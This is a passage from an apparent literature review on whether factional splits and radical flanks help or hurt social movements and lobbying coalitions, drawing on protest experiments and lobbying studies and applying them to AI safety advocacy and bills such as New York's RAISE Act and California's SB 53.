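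Cunningham counted concessions, many of which fell far short of independence, while Krause asked whether movements achieved their main aims. Both could be right if division brings a movement more small gains but makes its main aim harder to achieve. However, Krause's evidence comes from only two national movements, and his theory allows for many small organisations as long as one group clearly leads.

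Division can also prolong fighting. David Cunningham found in *Veto Players and Civil War Duration* (2006) that civil wars last longer when more parties can each keep the war going alone, because a settlement must satisfy all of them. Gerlach's loose protest networks posed a milder version of the same problem.

Three things probably carry over to lobbying: officials often do not know what a divided movement would accept, they have an incentive to reward its moderates, and the moderates cannot promise that everyone else will stop. The ability to block a settlement mostly does not carry over. An armed faction that rejects a peace deal can continue the war, but a protest group that dislikes a bill cannot stop lawmakers from passing it. It can only make voting for the bill less attractive or keep campaigning afterwards.

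A state may also concede something to a divided armed movement because each faction can kill people, while a committee chair who ignores a divided set of lobby groups runs no such risk. Division may therefore bring peaceful advocates fewer concessions than it brings separatists. In another respect, the studies of separatists may make division look worse than it would be in peaceful politics, because armed factions may attack each other and lobby groups usually do not.

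### Failure as a cause of splits

All these studies have to deal with *reverse causation*, the possibility that failure causes splits rather than splits causing failure. When a campaign fails, funds shrink, members leave, and those who remain argue over who or what is to blame. A researcher who later finds a split and a defeat in the same group may easily mistake which came first.

A hypothetical example using Gamson's totals illustrates how far this could distort the result. Of his 53 groups, 26 won new advantages and 27 did not. Suppose that 6 of the winners and 18 of the losers split, that all 6 winners split before their victories, and that 12 of the 18 losers split only after they had lost.

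| Groups | Number | Won new advantages | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split at any time | 24 | 6 | 25% |
| Never split | 29 | 20 | 69% |
| Split before the outcome was clear | 12 | 6 | 50% |
| All other groups | 41 | 20 | 49% |

The first two rows make splits look disastrous because they include splits that happened too late to affect the result. The last two rows cover the same groups but leave out those late splits, and the difference disappears. Controlling for other characteristics does not fix this error, which comes from ignoring the order of events. Researchers need to know when each split happened, and critics complained that Gamson's design was static and paid too little attention to time.

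Victory can also cause splits. Kretschmer observes that after a major win, the people who cared only about that issue go home, while the rest have to agree on a new goal and may find that they want different things. If a researcher counts the earlier win as a success for a divided movement, schism will look less harmful than it is. Partial concessions can also divide a movement. Irish republicans split over the treaty that Britain offered them in 1921, which gave them much of what they wanted but not a republic, and the split led to civil war. Cunningham found that divided movements receive more concessions, but some of that relationship could arise because concessions divide movements.

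Splits can also be correlated with failure when neither causes the other, because unsuccessful groups have more years in which to split. If groups have a steady 3 percent chance of splitting each year, a group that wins after five years has a 14 percent chance of having split by then, while one that campaigns for thirty years without winning has a 60 percent chance. Goldstone's model, in which the timing of success is largely luck, makes this a serious possibility for Gamson's data.

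Outside pressure might cause both a movement's split and its failure. The sociologist Deborah Balser compared four organisations, including Students for a Democratic Society (SDS) and Earth First!, and traced their splits partly to outside pressures such as government infiltration and repression. When SDS had fewer political opportunities, one wing turned towards violence, and another argued that violence was losing SDS public support. The same conditions would have made it hard for a united SDS to win anything.

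Diarmuid Maguire found that disagreements in the British anti-nuclear movement, which had existed from the beginning, became much more visible when the movement declined. Historical records may therefore miss splits in growing movements, including some that did no harm.

### Better evidence since 2020

Newer studies address some of these problems by following smaller units, such as individual organisations, over time. In 2020 Cunningham, Marianne Dahl and Anne Frugé released the Strategies of Resistance Data Project, which records the tactics of more than 1,100 organisations in self-determination movements between 1960 and 2005. Researchers can use such data to examine whether a movement's chances of success changed after a new organisation appeared, and whether they had already been falling beforehand.

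Grandy and Hiatt's hydropower study also examines individual decisions instead of the fates of whole movements. Some doubt remains about whether opposition caused the delays, because a slow approval gives opponents longer to organise. That might explain the delays where regulators had wide discretion, but not the quicker approvals where they had little, so this contrast is the most convincing part of the study.

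Omar Wasow used a stronger method in *Agenda Seeding* (2020), though he studied protest tactics rather than splits. Places with violent protests differ from other places in many ways that might affect voting, so Wasow used rainfall, which keeps people off the streets but has little to do with their politics, to isolate the effect of violent protest in 1968. He estimated that violent protests moved between 1.5 and 7.9 percent of white voters towards the Republicans, probably enough to decide that year's presidential election.

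For splits, the equivalent of rain would be an outside event that breaks up some movements and leaves similar ones whole. One candidate is the sudden death of a leader who had held rival factions together. But such deaths are rare, and that leader was often also the movement's best negotiator, so a researcher would struggle to tell whether the split or the loss of the negotiator had reduced the movement's influence.

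## Experiments on radical and moderate wings

Experimenters can separate cause from effect by inventing a movement. They write a news story about two protest groups, change one detail, such as whether one group throws stones, and randomly assign people to read one version. If readers of the two versions then differ in how much they support the groups, the changed detail is the likely reason. Reverse causation isn't a problem because the experimenters made up the quarrel, so a defeat can't have caused it. But most of these experiments measure only what people say about groups they heard of a few minutes earlier.

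### What extreme protest does to the protesters' own cause

Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020), in *The activist's dilemma*, reported six experiments. They preregistered three, recording their plans before collecting data. According to Psyciencia, a Spanish-language psychology site, 3,399 people took part. Participants learned about a milder or a more extreme protest for causes that included animal rights, Black Lives Matter, and opposition to Donald Trump and to abortion. A protest counted as extreme if onlookers would see it as harmful to others, highly disruptive or both, such as blocking a highway or vandalising property.

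In all six experiments in *Extreme action costs popular support for protest movements, new study finds* (2020), people supported the movement less when its protest was more extreme. In five of the six, they also became less supportive of its central cause. Their earlier politics made little difference, and even natural sympathisers reacted this way. Activists seem to expect the opposite. In an earlier working paper by the same team, *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements*, self-described activists were willing to use extreme tactics because they thought these won people over.

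The same protests can also get a movement noticed and put pressure on institutions. James Ozden, founder of Social Change Lab, objects in *Feinberg et al., 2020* that the experiments leave out this advantage. An experimenter makes everyone read about the protest, while in real life far more people hear about a blocked motorway than about a march. Ozden thinks a blockade can therefore do more good overall even if it does less good per viewer.

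Ozden's argument holds only if the blockade does at least some good per viewer, compared with hearing nothing. If it does harm, wider coverage multiplies the harm. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* describes a preregistered experiment with a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens, which compared a control condition with four climate protests: a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transport and damage to infrastructure. The extreme protests reduced support for the group, willingness to join the climate movement and support for policies such as a carbon tax, and the drop was larger for more extreme protests. So Ozden's defence looks weak for public support, at least in France. It is stronger for agenda influence, because officials may take up an issue that is in the news even if the public dislikes the people who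 put it there.

### Radical tactics and radical demands

A group that loses support by blocking roads may still help its more moderate allies. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) tested this with 2,772 people in two online experiments, reported in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*. Participants read about one group and then about a moderate group. The experimenters varied the description of the first group and kept the description of the moderate group identical, so any difference in how people rated the moderates had to come from what they had read about the first group.

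The animal rights experiment had 1,116 participants, with equal numbers of Republicans, Democrats and independents. Each read about a group that wanted either better conditions on factory farms or a complete end to eating animals. The group either held marches and teach-ins or blocked traffic, poured animal blood on streets and delivery trucks, and sometimes advocated violence against farmers. Participants then rated a separate moderate group that held peaceful demonstrations. Average support for the moderate group on a seven-point scale was 5.25 among people who had read about radical tactics and 5.01 among the rest.

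The climate experiment, with 1,656 participants, followed the same pattern. One group's demands and tactics varied. It wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within one year. It either marched peacefully or damaged company property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. The other, more moderate group lobbied, petitioned and trained local people. Support for the moderate group was 73.2 out of 100 when the first group used radical tactics and 69.3 when it marched peacefully. Stated willingness to attend the moderate group's events or sign its petitions was also higher after radical tactics, at 53.1 compared with 48.9.

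These gains are small. In both experiments, support for the moderates rose by about 0.14 standard deviations, a unit based on how much individual answers vary. If one person read the radical version and another the peaceful one, the first would support the moderates more strongly about 54 times in 100. The radicals lost much more than the moderates gained. In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics cut support for the group that used them from 3.94 to 2.99, a drop roughly four times the moderates' gain.

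Radical demands did little to help the moderate group. In the animal rights experiment, they made people identify slightly more with the group but did not reliably raise support for it. In the climate experiment, they changed none of the ratings. Simpson and colleagues suspect that the public trusts what a group does more than what it says it wants. Part of the reason may be that the descriptions of tactics differed more than the descriptions of demands. Participants rated the climate group's radical tactics 46 points more radical than its peaceful ones, but its radical demands only 26 points more radical than its moderate ones.

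Radical tactics may help moderates more when the radical group's demands are modest. In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics raised support for the moderates by 0.42 points when the radical group had modest demands, and by only 0.05 when it wanted to end meat-eating. The corresponding gains in the climate experiment were 5.1 and 2.6. Both differences could be due to chance. If the pattern is real, it fits the condition that factions need a shared demand, since a flank helped most when it wanted roughly what the moderates wanted. It would also be discouraging for AI safety, whose boldest members, the treaty drafters, combine drastic demands with conventional tactics.

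Two features of the design limit what it can tell us about splits. Participants all read about two groups, one moderate and the other either radical or peaceful, so no one read about an undivided movement. The setting also favoured contrast, as Simpson and colleagues acknowledge, because participants read about the groups within minutes of each other and no opponent told them that the two were the same. Some of the radicals' bad reputation also seems to carry over to the moderates. In the climate experiment, after the researchers adjusted for how much support participants thought the moderates had from other people, the remaining effect of radical tactics was negative.

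### Two studies that disagree, and a large one that found nothing

Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024), in *The Radical Flank*, ran similar experiments before they knew of Simpson and colleagues' results. They also tested how the contrast affects the radicals. Each participant read an invented newspaper article about two groups that were both peaceful, both violent, or one peaceful and one violent. They measured support as willingness to join a group's protests, give it money or share its posts, on a seven-point scale.

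The British study had 485 participants and described a dispute over a university's cuts to sustainable food at its events. The peaceful version of PlanetVeg, the larger group, held a demonstration and emailed staff and students. The violent version of SuperGreens harassed people who ignored its petition, and a security guard was injured at its demonstration. Support for the peaceful PlanetVeg was 4.12 when SuperGreens was violent and 3.36 when it was peaceful, an effect of 0.50 standard deviations. The contrast reduced support for SuperGreens only slightly, from 2.07 beside a violent PlanetVeg to 1.86 beside a peaceful one, and that difference could be due to chance.

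In the American study, 455 people read about a campaign against fracking in Uintah County. This time the radicals lost support when paired with moderates, and the moderates barely gained any. Support for the violent group, Stop Fracking, was 1.91 when it was paired with a peaceful group and 2.70 when it was paired with another violent group. Support for the peaceful group, Green Uintah, was 3.83 when it was paired with the violent Stop Fracking and 3.56 when it was paired with a peaceful version, a difference that could be due to chance.

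| Experiment | People in the comparison | Moderates' support beside a peaceful group | Moderates' support beside a radical group | Gain in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal rights, US | 1,116 | 5.01 of 7 | 5.25 of 7 | 0.14 |
| Climate, US | 1,656 | 69.3 of 100 | 73.2 of 100 | 0.14 |
| University food, UK | 319 | 3.36 of 7 | 4.12 of 7 | 0.50 |
| Fracking, US | 305 | 3.56 of 7 | 3.83 of 7 | 0.16, could be chance |

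Only the fracking article told readers that the two groups had once been a single movement and had split over tactics. Dasch and colleagues suggest that this could explain the difference between their studies. People may give moderates less credit for being peaceful if they know the moderates used to work with the rioters. That would matter here because the public would then reward a separate moderate group more than one that has just broken away. But the studies also differed in country, issue and severity of the violence, so the split is only one possible explanation.

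Another possibility is that the fracking study was too small. With about 150 people in each group, it had roughly a 29 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.16. When Dasch and colleagues reran both analyses while holding constant how people rated the other group, they found gains for the moderates and losses for the radicals in both studies. There is reason to be cautious about this result, because violence lowers the radicals' rating and people who like one group tend to like the other. Someone who still rates the violent group fairly well is therefore probably a keen supporter of the whole cause. Comparing people with equal ratings of that group can make the moderates appear to gain even if no contrast took place.

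A large enough replication could settle the matter. Kane (2025), in *Replication of The Radical Flank*, calculated that he would need 1,230 people, 615 per version, for an 80 percent chance of detecting the American effect. His budget pointed to about 500, which would give him a chance of around 43 percent, so a null result would be only weak evidence against the effect. His October 2025 report contains a plan and a pilot with ten responses, but no findings yet.

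The French experiment is the strongest evidence against the idea that a radical flank helps moderates. Its participants became no more supportive of a moderate climate group after they read about extreme protest. If the 8,001 people were spread evenly over the control condition and the four protests, each version had about 1,600 readers, enough to detect an effect of 0.14 about 98% of the time, so a small sample is unlikely to explain the missing effect. Martijn van Zomeren, one of Dasch's co-authors, had earlier told Stanford Social Innovation Review that Feinberg and colleagues' findings needed research in other cultural and political contexts. The French experiment found the same harm to the protesters but no benefit to the moderates.

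### A motorway blockade before and after

In November 2022 the British protest group Just Stop Oil spent a week blocking the M25, the motorway around London, by climbing on the gantries above it. In *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*, Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024) looked for a flank effect among people reacting to a real protest. The polling company YouGov surveyed a nationally representative sample just before the blockade and again in the week or so after it, and 1,415 people answered both times.

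By the end, 92 percent had heard of Just Stop Oil. Support for Friends of the Earth, a much older and more moderate environmental organisation, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil grew most tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth and to identify with it more.

The survey had no control group, and could hardly have had one, because the blockade was national news. The United Nations climate conference COP27 was under way at the same time. Support for climate policies rose more than support for Friends of the Earth, and the researchers attribute most of that rise to the conference. They infer a flank effect because growing awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with growing support for Friends of the Earth but not for climate policies. The pattern is suggestive, but people who follow climate news closely would probably have noticed both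 the blockade and Friends of the Earth.

Even if the link is causal, it is small. Average awareness rose by 0.21 points on the survey's scale, and each additional point of awareness was associated with 0.09 points more support for Friends of the Earth. The product is about 0.02 points, roughly a third of the 0.06-point rise in average support. The survey may also have contributed to the contrast, because respondents answered questions about the two organisations back to back.

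The results on policy were less favourable to the protesters. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil grew were, if anything, slightly less likely to become more supportive of climate policies, although that could be chance. As they learned more about Just Stop Oil, people who already disliked moderate climate groups seemed to move against climate policies, while sympathisers moved in favour. This trend was also weak. *Disruptive climate protests in the UK didn't lead to a loss* describes Social Change Lab's polling around an earlier Just Stop Oil campaign, which found no fall in support for climate policies. That campaign mostly blocked oil depots, so it inconvenienced fewer drivers.

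### Identification, and why causes differ

In most of these studies, people support a group when they identify with it, meaning they feel that its members are like them. In three of Feinberg and colleagues' experiments, participants judged extreme protest immoral, then felt less emotional connection with the protesters, identified with them less and so supported them less.

When a radical flank helps the moderates, a similar process works in reverse. The contrast makes the moderates look milder, so people who think of themselves as reasonable identify with them more easily. In Simpson and colleagues' experiments and Dasch and colleagues' British study, differences in identification statistically accounted for the rise in support.

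The experimenters measured identification but never changed it directly, which weakens this explanation. Someone who supports a group for other reasons may say that its members resemble her. Simpson and colleagues cite research that followed people over time and found that identification and support each influence the other, with identification having the stronger effect. They also found another possible explanation in the climate experiment. Participants who read about radical tactics thought that other people backed the moderates more, and this belief predicted their own support.

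If identification produces the effect, results should vary with the cause and the audience. A protester's methods can put people off the protesters without changing their view of the problem, especially if they formed that view long ago. Anthropocene's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two experiments by Jarren Nylund and colleagues, one with 178 Australian psychology students and one with a politically representative sample of 511 people in Britain. Participants read about either a peaceful rally or activists who blockaded a building and sprayed paint on it. It made no difference whether the building was a fossil fuel company's headquarters or a shop open to the public.

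In both experiments, people saw the disruptive activists as less moral, identified with them less and supported them less. But in the British one, disruption made people more concerned about climate change and more willing to act on it than the peaceful rally did. Nylund suggests that climate change is now so familiar that people can dislike the activists without turning against the cause. In a survey experiment published in 2025, Philippe Joly and colleagues found that people disliked mass obstruction by climate activists, but it did not significantly change their support for the activists' goals, whether or not the story included vigilantes who attacked the protesters.

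The results for climate protest differ: less support for policy in France, more concern in Britain, and no clear change in Joly's study. Some of the disagreement comes from asking different questions, since one protest could easily raise worry about warming and reduce support for a carbon tax. The comparisons also differ, because Nylund compared disruption with a peaceful rally, whereas the French researchers compared it with a control condition.

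The effect of a radical flank also depends on whose opinion a campaigner needs to change and how firmly those people hold it. In the fracking study, people with strong environmental sympathies reacted more sharply to violence than others did, and among them the peaceful group gained about half a point from the contrast. In research that Dasch and colleagues review, by contrast, disruptive but non-violent protest moved people who resisted a movement's aims and had little effect on those who already agreed. After the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests, conservatives expressed more support for the protesters' main policy goals where peaceful and violent protest had both happened nearby. In Barcelona, however, an unexpected riot reduced support for the anti-austerity movement.

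### A trial on the harms of AI

Public opinion about AI is newer and probably less settled than opinion about the climate, so findings from climate protest may transfer badly. In a preregistered trial in March 2026, Social Change Lab gave 3,467 British adults material about different harms from AI, then measured their willingness to act. On an index of relative willingness, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58 and damage to relationships 38. Human extinction came last with 14. More than a quarter of the participants also signed a real petition for AI regulation.

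*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a message test with 1,063 participants in which existential risk also ranked last for mobilising people. Jobs and children came top, whereas jobs were in the middle of the British ranking.

The trial cannot show whether groups that campaign on extinction hold back those that campaign on jobs or children, because it compared topics, not organisations. Its participants did not read about two groups with different demands, a group that blocked a road, or allies who had fallen out. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi came closer to testing this in experiments with 10,800 people in Britain and the United States. Stories about existential risk raised concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about AI's present harms. On that evidence, one wing's message does not distract people from the other's, though the experiments did not test the effect of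 tactics.

The ranking also covers only one audience. ControlAI has persuaded more than a hundred British parliamentarians to publicly back AI safety measures, and it talked about extinction while doing so. An argument that fails to move most voters may work on a legislator who has an hour to hear it and some power to act on it.

No published experiment seems to have tested flank effects in AI advocacy. According to Social Change Lab's funding proposal on Manifund, a site where projects look for donors, there was virtually no empirical research on how to mobilise people around AI governance. The experiments it proposed also compared harms. A direct test would not be hard to design. Participants would read about a moderate AI group alongside either a peaceful group or one that blockades data centres, and the experimenters would vary the second group's demands separately. Detecting an effect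 of 0.14 standard deviations would take about 800 people per version.

Such a test would need two more versions to show the effects of a split. In one, participants would read about a single united organisation. In the other, the radicals would publicly accuse the moderates of selling out, which never happens in the stories used by Simpson and colleagues or Dasch and colleagues. Real factions often make this accusation, and it could change the result in either direction. It might persuade onlookers that the moderates are independent of the radicals, or it might give them a poor opinion of both groups.

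Contrast also needs an audience that has heard of both groups. Nearly everyone in Britain knew of Just Stop Oil by the end of the motorway campaign. AI protest groups are far less famous, so for now any flank effect on public opinion is likely to be weak, whether it helps or hurts moderate groups. The effect could be much stronger among officials and journalists who follow AI closely, but the experiments recruited ordinary members of the public.

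### From public support to law

Even if a radical flank raised public support for a moderate AI group by a few points, it is unclear whether lawmakers would notice. *UK Compass*, a survey of 2,911 British adults in December 2025, found that 85 percent wanted stronger laws to make AI safe and only 10 percent had confidence in voluntary industry guidelines. People who favoured regulation were also more likely to vote. Even so, the government's promised AI bill had stalled by mid-2026.

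One reason is that agreeing with a survey question doesn't commit a voter to act on it. She may want stronger AI laws and still choose a candidate on the cost of living, in which case her member of parliament loses nothing by ignoring her view of AI. Companies that oppose a bill, by contrast, employ staff to follow it line by line. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared American policy with public opinion on nearly 1,800 questions over two decades. Once they accounted for what affluent people and organised interests wanted, the preferences of average citizens had almost no independent effect on policy.

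Most of those questions never became prominent, and public opinion may matter more on the few that do. If so, advocates of AI regulation need attention and pressure more than they need agreement. That eases the activist's dilemma for them, because a movement with 85 percent support and little public urgency can trade a few points of support for attention at less risk than one struggling to reach half. But the support may be shallow. Many of the 85 percent have never heard a politician they trust argue against regulation, and a disruptive protest would give opponents a good opportunity to start making that case.

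Protest may also influence lawmakers directly, without first changing public opinion. Ruud Wouters and Stefaan Walgrave tested this in *Demonstrating Power* (2017) by showing Belgian politicians television news reports about a demonstration. They varied the number of protesters, how respectable and committed they seemed, and whether they agreed among themselves. Large numbers and agreement did most to change the politicians' views, the importance they gave the issue and what they said they would do about it. The disagreement was within a single demonstration, so the experiment does not show how politicians react to separate organisations that pursue the same law by different means. Still, the results suggest that judging a split only by its effect on the public could be misleading, because a quarrel that makes moderates look reasonable to voters could also make the whole movement less convincing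 to lawmakers.

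## Studies of lobbying coalitions

Wouters and Walgrave asked politicians what they would do about an issue, but answers in an experiment may not lead to a law. Political scientists who study lobbying instead take a finished law or regulation and check which organisations got what they had asked for. Few of them study splits directly, but they compare large coalitions with small ones, agreed with divided, and uniform with mixed. These comparisons indicate what a movement loses when its allies stop asking for the same thing.

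### How researchers measure success

Most of this research measures *preference attainment*, meaning how closely the outcome matches what a group wanted. Researchers identify each group's request from interviews, letters to legislators or written comments on draft agency rules, then compare it with the final text and score the match.

A side's score for lobbying success depends heavily on the scale. New York's RAISE Act, a 2025 law on the safety of the most powerful AI models, set a fine of $10 million for a first violation. According to San Francisco Public Press (2026), an amendment that the governor negotiated cut this to $1 million. If a researcher scores each side as having won all, part or none of what it wanted, a campaigner who wanted the full fine and a company that wanted no fine both won part. Measured in dollars, the company got nine-tenths of what it wanted and the campaigner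 one-tenth. But if the question is whether New York should have such a law at all, the campaigner won outright.

Even a perfect score does not prove influence, because a group may have wanted what lawmakers already planned to do. Groups also choose their requests based partly on what they can get. A group that asks only for what it expects to win will score better than one that asks for something drastic, even if the drastic request had more effect on the law. By this measure, a group that lobbies for AI transparency rules would nearly always look more successful than MIRI, which wants a treaty.

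### Who wins in Washington

The largest study of this kind is *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009). To avoid handpicking famous disputes, the researchers sampled organisations from the reports that American lobbyists must file by law, giving the busiest a better chance of selection. They asked a lobbyist at each one to name the most recent federal issue he or she had worked on, which produced 98 issues ranging from trade with China to Medicaid payments for social workers' services in nursing homes. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002 and followed every issue for about four years.

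*Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner et al., 2009) sorts 2,221 advocates into 214 *sides*. A side is everyone who wants the same outcome, whether or not they work together. On this definition, a schism does not divide a side if the factions still want the same outcome.

Policy had not changed on 68 of the 98 issues after two years, and still had not changed on 58 after four. When it did change, the change was more often significant than modest.

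Having more allies helped little. The correlation between the number of advocates on a side and its success was 0.09 after two years and 0.10 after four, and neither figure was statistically significant. With 214 sides, the true correlation could plausibly be as high as about 0.2, but even that would account for only about 4 percent of the variation in success.

In simple comparisons by Baumgartner and colleagues, the side with more money or other resources won between 45 and 56 percent of the time, depending on the resource. One reason for this weak relationship is that a strong push for change provokes a strong defence, so the two sides often end up evenly matched. Another is that rich and poor groups often share a side, and so win or lose together.

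Allies inside government mattered more than campaign contributions. *Partners in Advocacy* (Mahoney and Baumgartner 2015) reports that the side with more high-level officials won 78 percent of the time, while the side with more campaign contributions won 50 percent. The White House mattered most. A typical side that wanted change had a 24 percent chance of getting some within two years if the president's administration was not defending existing policy, and a 6 percent chance if it was.

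Yackee (2010), reviewing the book, doubted whether officials' support should count as a resource. Lobbyists spend much of their time trying to win that support, so having it may mean they have already achieved part of their goal. Someone who attributes a side's victory to the committee chair's support still has to explain how the side gained that support.

Mahoney and Baumgartner's explanation is that officials have little time and choose fights they think they can win. They look at everyone working on an issue and pay little attention to any one group's wealth. They join when a side is strong and already has prominent officials on it, and hold back when there is bitter partisan conflict or too much news coverage. If so, a protest campaign that raises an issue's profile may also make it less attractive to the officials who could have led on it. However, Baumgartner and colleagues found no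 reliable link between an issue's prominence and whether policy changed.

*Lobbying and Policy Change* found that opponents of change almost always formed a single side, because they all wanted to keep the existing policy. Reformers can want many different changes, and on 22 of the 98 issues they worked against one another. Baumgartner and colleagues think this makes change less likely. They could not confirm this with their statistical model, because it combines division among allies with other obstacles, such as cost and missing data, and these had no clear effect as a group.

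### Agreement and numbers

The importance of agreement is clearer in research on *rulemaking*, the process by which American agencies turn broad laws into detailed regulations. In *Lobbying Coalitions and Government Policy Change* (2012), David Nelson and Susan Webb Yackee found that coalitions lobbying federal agencies over their rules had influence when their members agreed on a position and when they included people who could supply technical information. An agency has to defend its rule in detail, possibly in court, so an ally who can explain how a test works may be more useful than one who only adds a signature.

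Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, studied a later stage, when the president's Office of Management and Budget reviews draft regulations. Across more than 1,500 regulations, lobbying was associated with changes to the text, especially when the lobbying groups agreed. Regulations were more likely to change when only businesses lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did.

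These results suggest that agreement matters more than numbers, though they probably overstate the difference. Small technical corrections are easier than large reforms, both for groups to agree on and for officials to make. Haeder and Yackee also measure consensus among everyone who lobbied, including potential opponents. An AI safety coalition that settled all its internal disagreements would still face companies that wanted something else, so it could achieve only part of the agreement that seems to move officials.

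A group can also gain by connecting factions. Michael Heaney and Geoffrey Lorenz studied 115 interest groups involved in the 2003 American law that added prescription drugs to Medicare, the public health insurance for older people. They interviewed representatives of 102 of these groups and recorded which coalitions each had joined (Heaney 2013, *Coalition Portfolios in Interest Group Politics*). Joining more coalitions, or larger ones, did not improve a group's reputation for influence, but belonging to coalitions whose other members had no connection with each other did. Such a group hears news early from several camps, and officials can see that it has found common ground.

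After Congress passed the law and attention turned to carrying it out, the network of coalitions became less factionalised, and groups that had worked across factions, such as the health consumer organisation Families USA, gained less from doing so. A split may therefore raise the standing of the few organisations that both factions still trust, even if it harms the movement as a whole. However, the study measured reputation, and people may credit a well-connected group with influence simply because they see it often.

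### Unlikely partners

Lobbyists like to recruit unexpected allies, hoping officials will see the alliance as a sign of broad support. In 1999, telephone companies began a campaign to abolish a 3 percent tax on phone bills that Congress introduced in 1898 to help pay for the war with Spain. The companies paid for the whole campaign and recruited consumer groups and Mexican-American organisations, whose members reported some of the highest long-distance bills in the country. One member of the coalition told Baumgartner and colleagues that the coalition needed to "put a human face on this".

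*Does Money Buy Power?* (Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2007) describes a coalition that failed to win a tax cut despite having nearly 100 groups and no organised opponents. Only two members of the House of Representatives voted against its bill, but Senate leaders gave other business priority until the session ran out. By the next Congress, the budget surplus that would have paid for the cut had disappeared. Part of the tax ended six years later, after a series of court rulings.

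Dwidar's *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (2021) examined comments that organisations had signed jointly on nearly 350 federal rules proposed between 2005 and 2015. Agencies favoured recommendations from coalitions that contained different types of organisation, but not from coalitions that were bipartisan or dominated by business. A politically mixed coalition may be worth more in Congress, where members need votes from both parties more often than agencies do. Lorenz argues in LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress* that a bill needs a different kind of support to be viable under divided government.

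This complicates the case for very broad AI alliances, such as the one that included Steve Bannon, labour unions and progressives. Such an alliance may help a bill through a divided legislature, but Dwidar's results give little reason to expect it to impress the officials who later write the rules. Those officials might care more about whether it included engineers, unions and consumer groups than whether it included both Republicans and Democrats.

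### When diversity hurts

Wiebke Marie Junk's *When Diversity Works* (2019) compared lobbying coalitions on 50 issues in five European countries. Coalitions of similar groups were more likely to succeed on issues that attracted little public attention, while diverse coalitions did better on prominent issues.

She explains this by comparing the value of a coalition's signal to officials with the difficulty of running the coalition. A diverse coalition shows politicians that many parts of society want the same thing, which is most useful to them when voters are watching. But its members want different things and have to agree on a plan, and some may leave the work to others. On an obscure issue, they take on these problems to send a signal that few politicians need.

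Dwidar found nearly the opposite: coalitions had more influence when an issue was less prominent. The two studies differ in country and institution, and perhaps more importantly in what they count as a coalition. Dwidar studied groups that signed joint comments, which takes little effort, while Junk studied coalitions that lobbied together, whose members had to keep cooperating. If diversity is harmful because it makes cooperation harder, it should do little harm when allies only sign a comment.

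Voters may care whether a state regulates AI, but hardly anyone outside the industry follows details such as how the law defines a safety incident. If Junk is right, a broad coalition is most useful for getting a bill passed, while a few like-minded groups with technical knowledge are better placed to defend its definitions. A schism that drove away the technical groups could then leave a movement able to pass laws but unable to stop opponents from weakening them.

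### What a business partner adds

Companies bring money and connections to a coalition. In Baumgartner and colleagues' data, the average corporation or trade association spent about $1 million on lobbying, more than five times as much as the average citizens' group. Compared with citizens' groups, businesses employed more than three times as many recent government officials to lobby for them, and were more than twice as likely to work with allies at the top of government, such as party leaders and the White House.

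*Policy Influence*, Devin Judge-Lord's study of coalitions that lobby American agencies, found that coalitions did better when they mobilised more members of Congress. Legislators sided mostly with business-led coalitions, and less with the public interest coalitions that run most pressure campaigns. An advocacy group that finds an industry partner may gain access to legislators who would not have responded to it alone.

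But citizens' groups can win without companies. On 16 issues in Baumgartner and colleagues' sample, business alone faced citizens' groups allied with unions or professional associations. Business won nine and the citizens' coalitions won seven. When business and labour were on opposing sides, business won nine times out of eleven. These samples are small, and the groups may have chosen to fight where they had a chance, but the results do not suggest that reformers need a company on their side.

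A partnership can also be limited to one issue. AIDS activists and drug companies usually fought over prices, but they lobbied together for public money to buy medicines for people without adequate insurance. Each company contributed $5,000 and each activist group $500, and they got more public funding. Neither side had to weaken a demand, because both wanted the same increase. In the same period, they were on opposite sides over whether to allow cheap copies of patented AIDS drugs for Africa. Congress dropped the provision allowing the copies, and President Clinton put it into effect by executive order.

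An alliance over regulation is harder, because the law will usually bind the company itself. The company can offer to support a bill, or at least stop opposing it, in return for changes, some of which appear in the bill's successive drafts.

### Reading the price in the text

To estimate what a coalition conceded for a company's support, a researcher can list every duty in a bill's first draft, find the version in which each one was weakened or removed, and compare those dates with the dates of the company's letters and endorsements. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) offers a partial example. It follows a California bill that required developers to disclose what data they had used to train their AI systems. Opponents objected to vague definitions and the exposure of trade secrets. Committees narrowed the definition of AI and required less detail, and the state Senate added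 exceptions. The final law had no provisions for enforcing the disclosures.

San Francisco Public Press made a similar comparison between the RAISE Act and California's SB 53, a 2025 law on safety at the largest AI developers, and found that the industry-friendly provisions New York added matched California's text by about 95 percent. The table lists some of the changes in these three laws, apart from the fines.

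| Law | Provision | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|---|
| California training data law | Detail that developers must disclose | "a description" | "a high-level summary" |
| California SB 53 | Audits by outside experts | Required | Dropped |
| New York RAISE Act | Theft of a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work | Report every theft | Report only if death or injury follows |
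| New York RAISE Act | Release of potentially unsafe models | Prohibited | No prohibition |

A comparison like this shows what the bills' supporters conceded, but not to whom. Anthropic was the only major AI company to back SB 53 publicly, after spending $200,000 on lobbying over it, and supporters may have dropped the audits to win that endorsement. But other companies were lobbying against the bill at the same time, and Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stronger one, SB 1047, a year earlier. Supporters might have dropped the audits to avoid a second veto, whatever Anthropic wanted. To blame a partner, a researcher would need evidence that the partner asked for the change and that the bill could have passed without the change.

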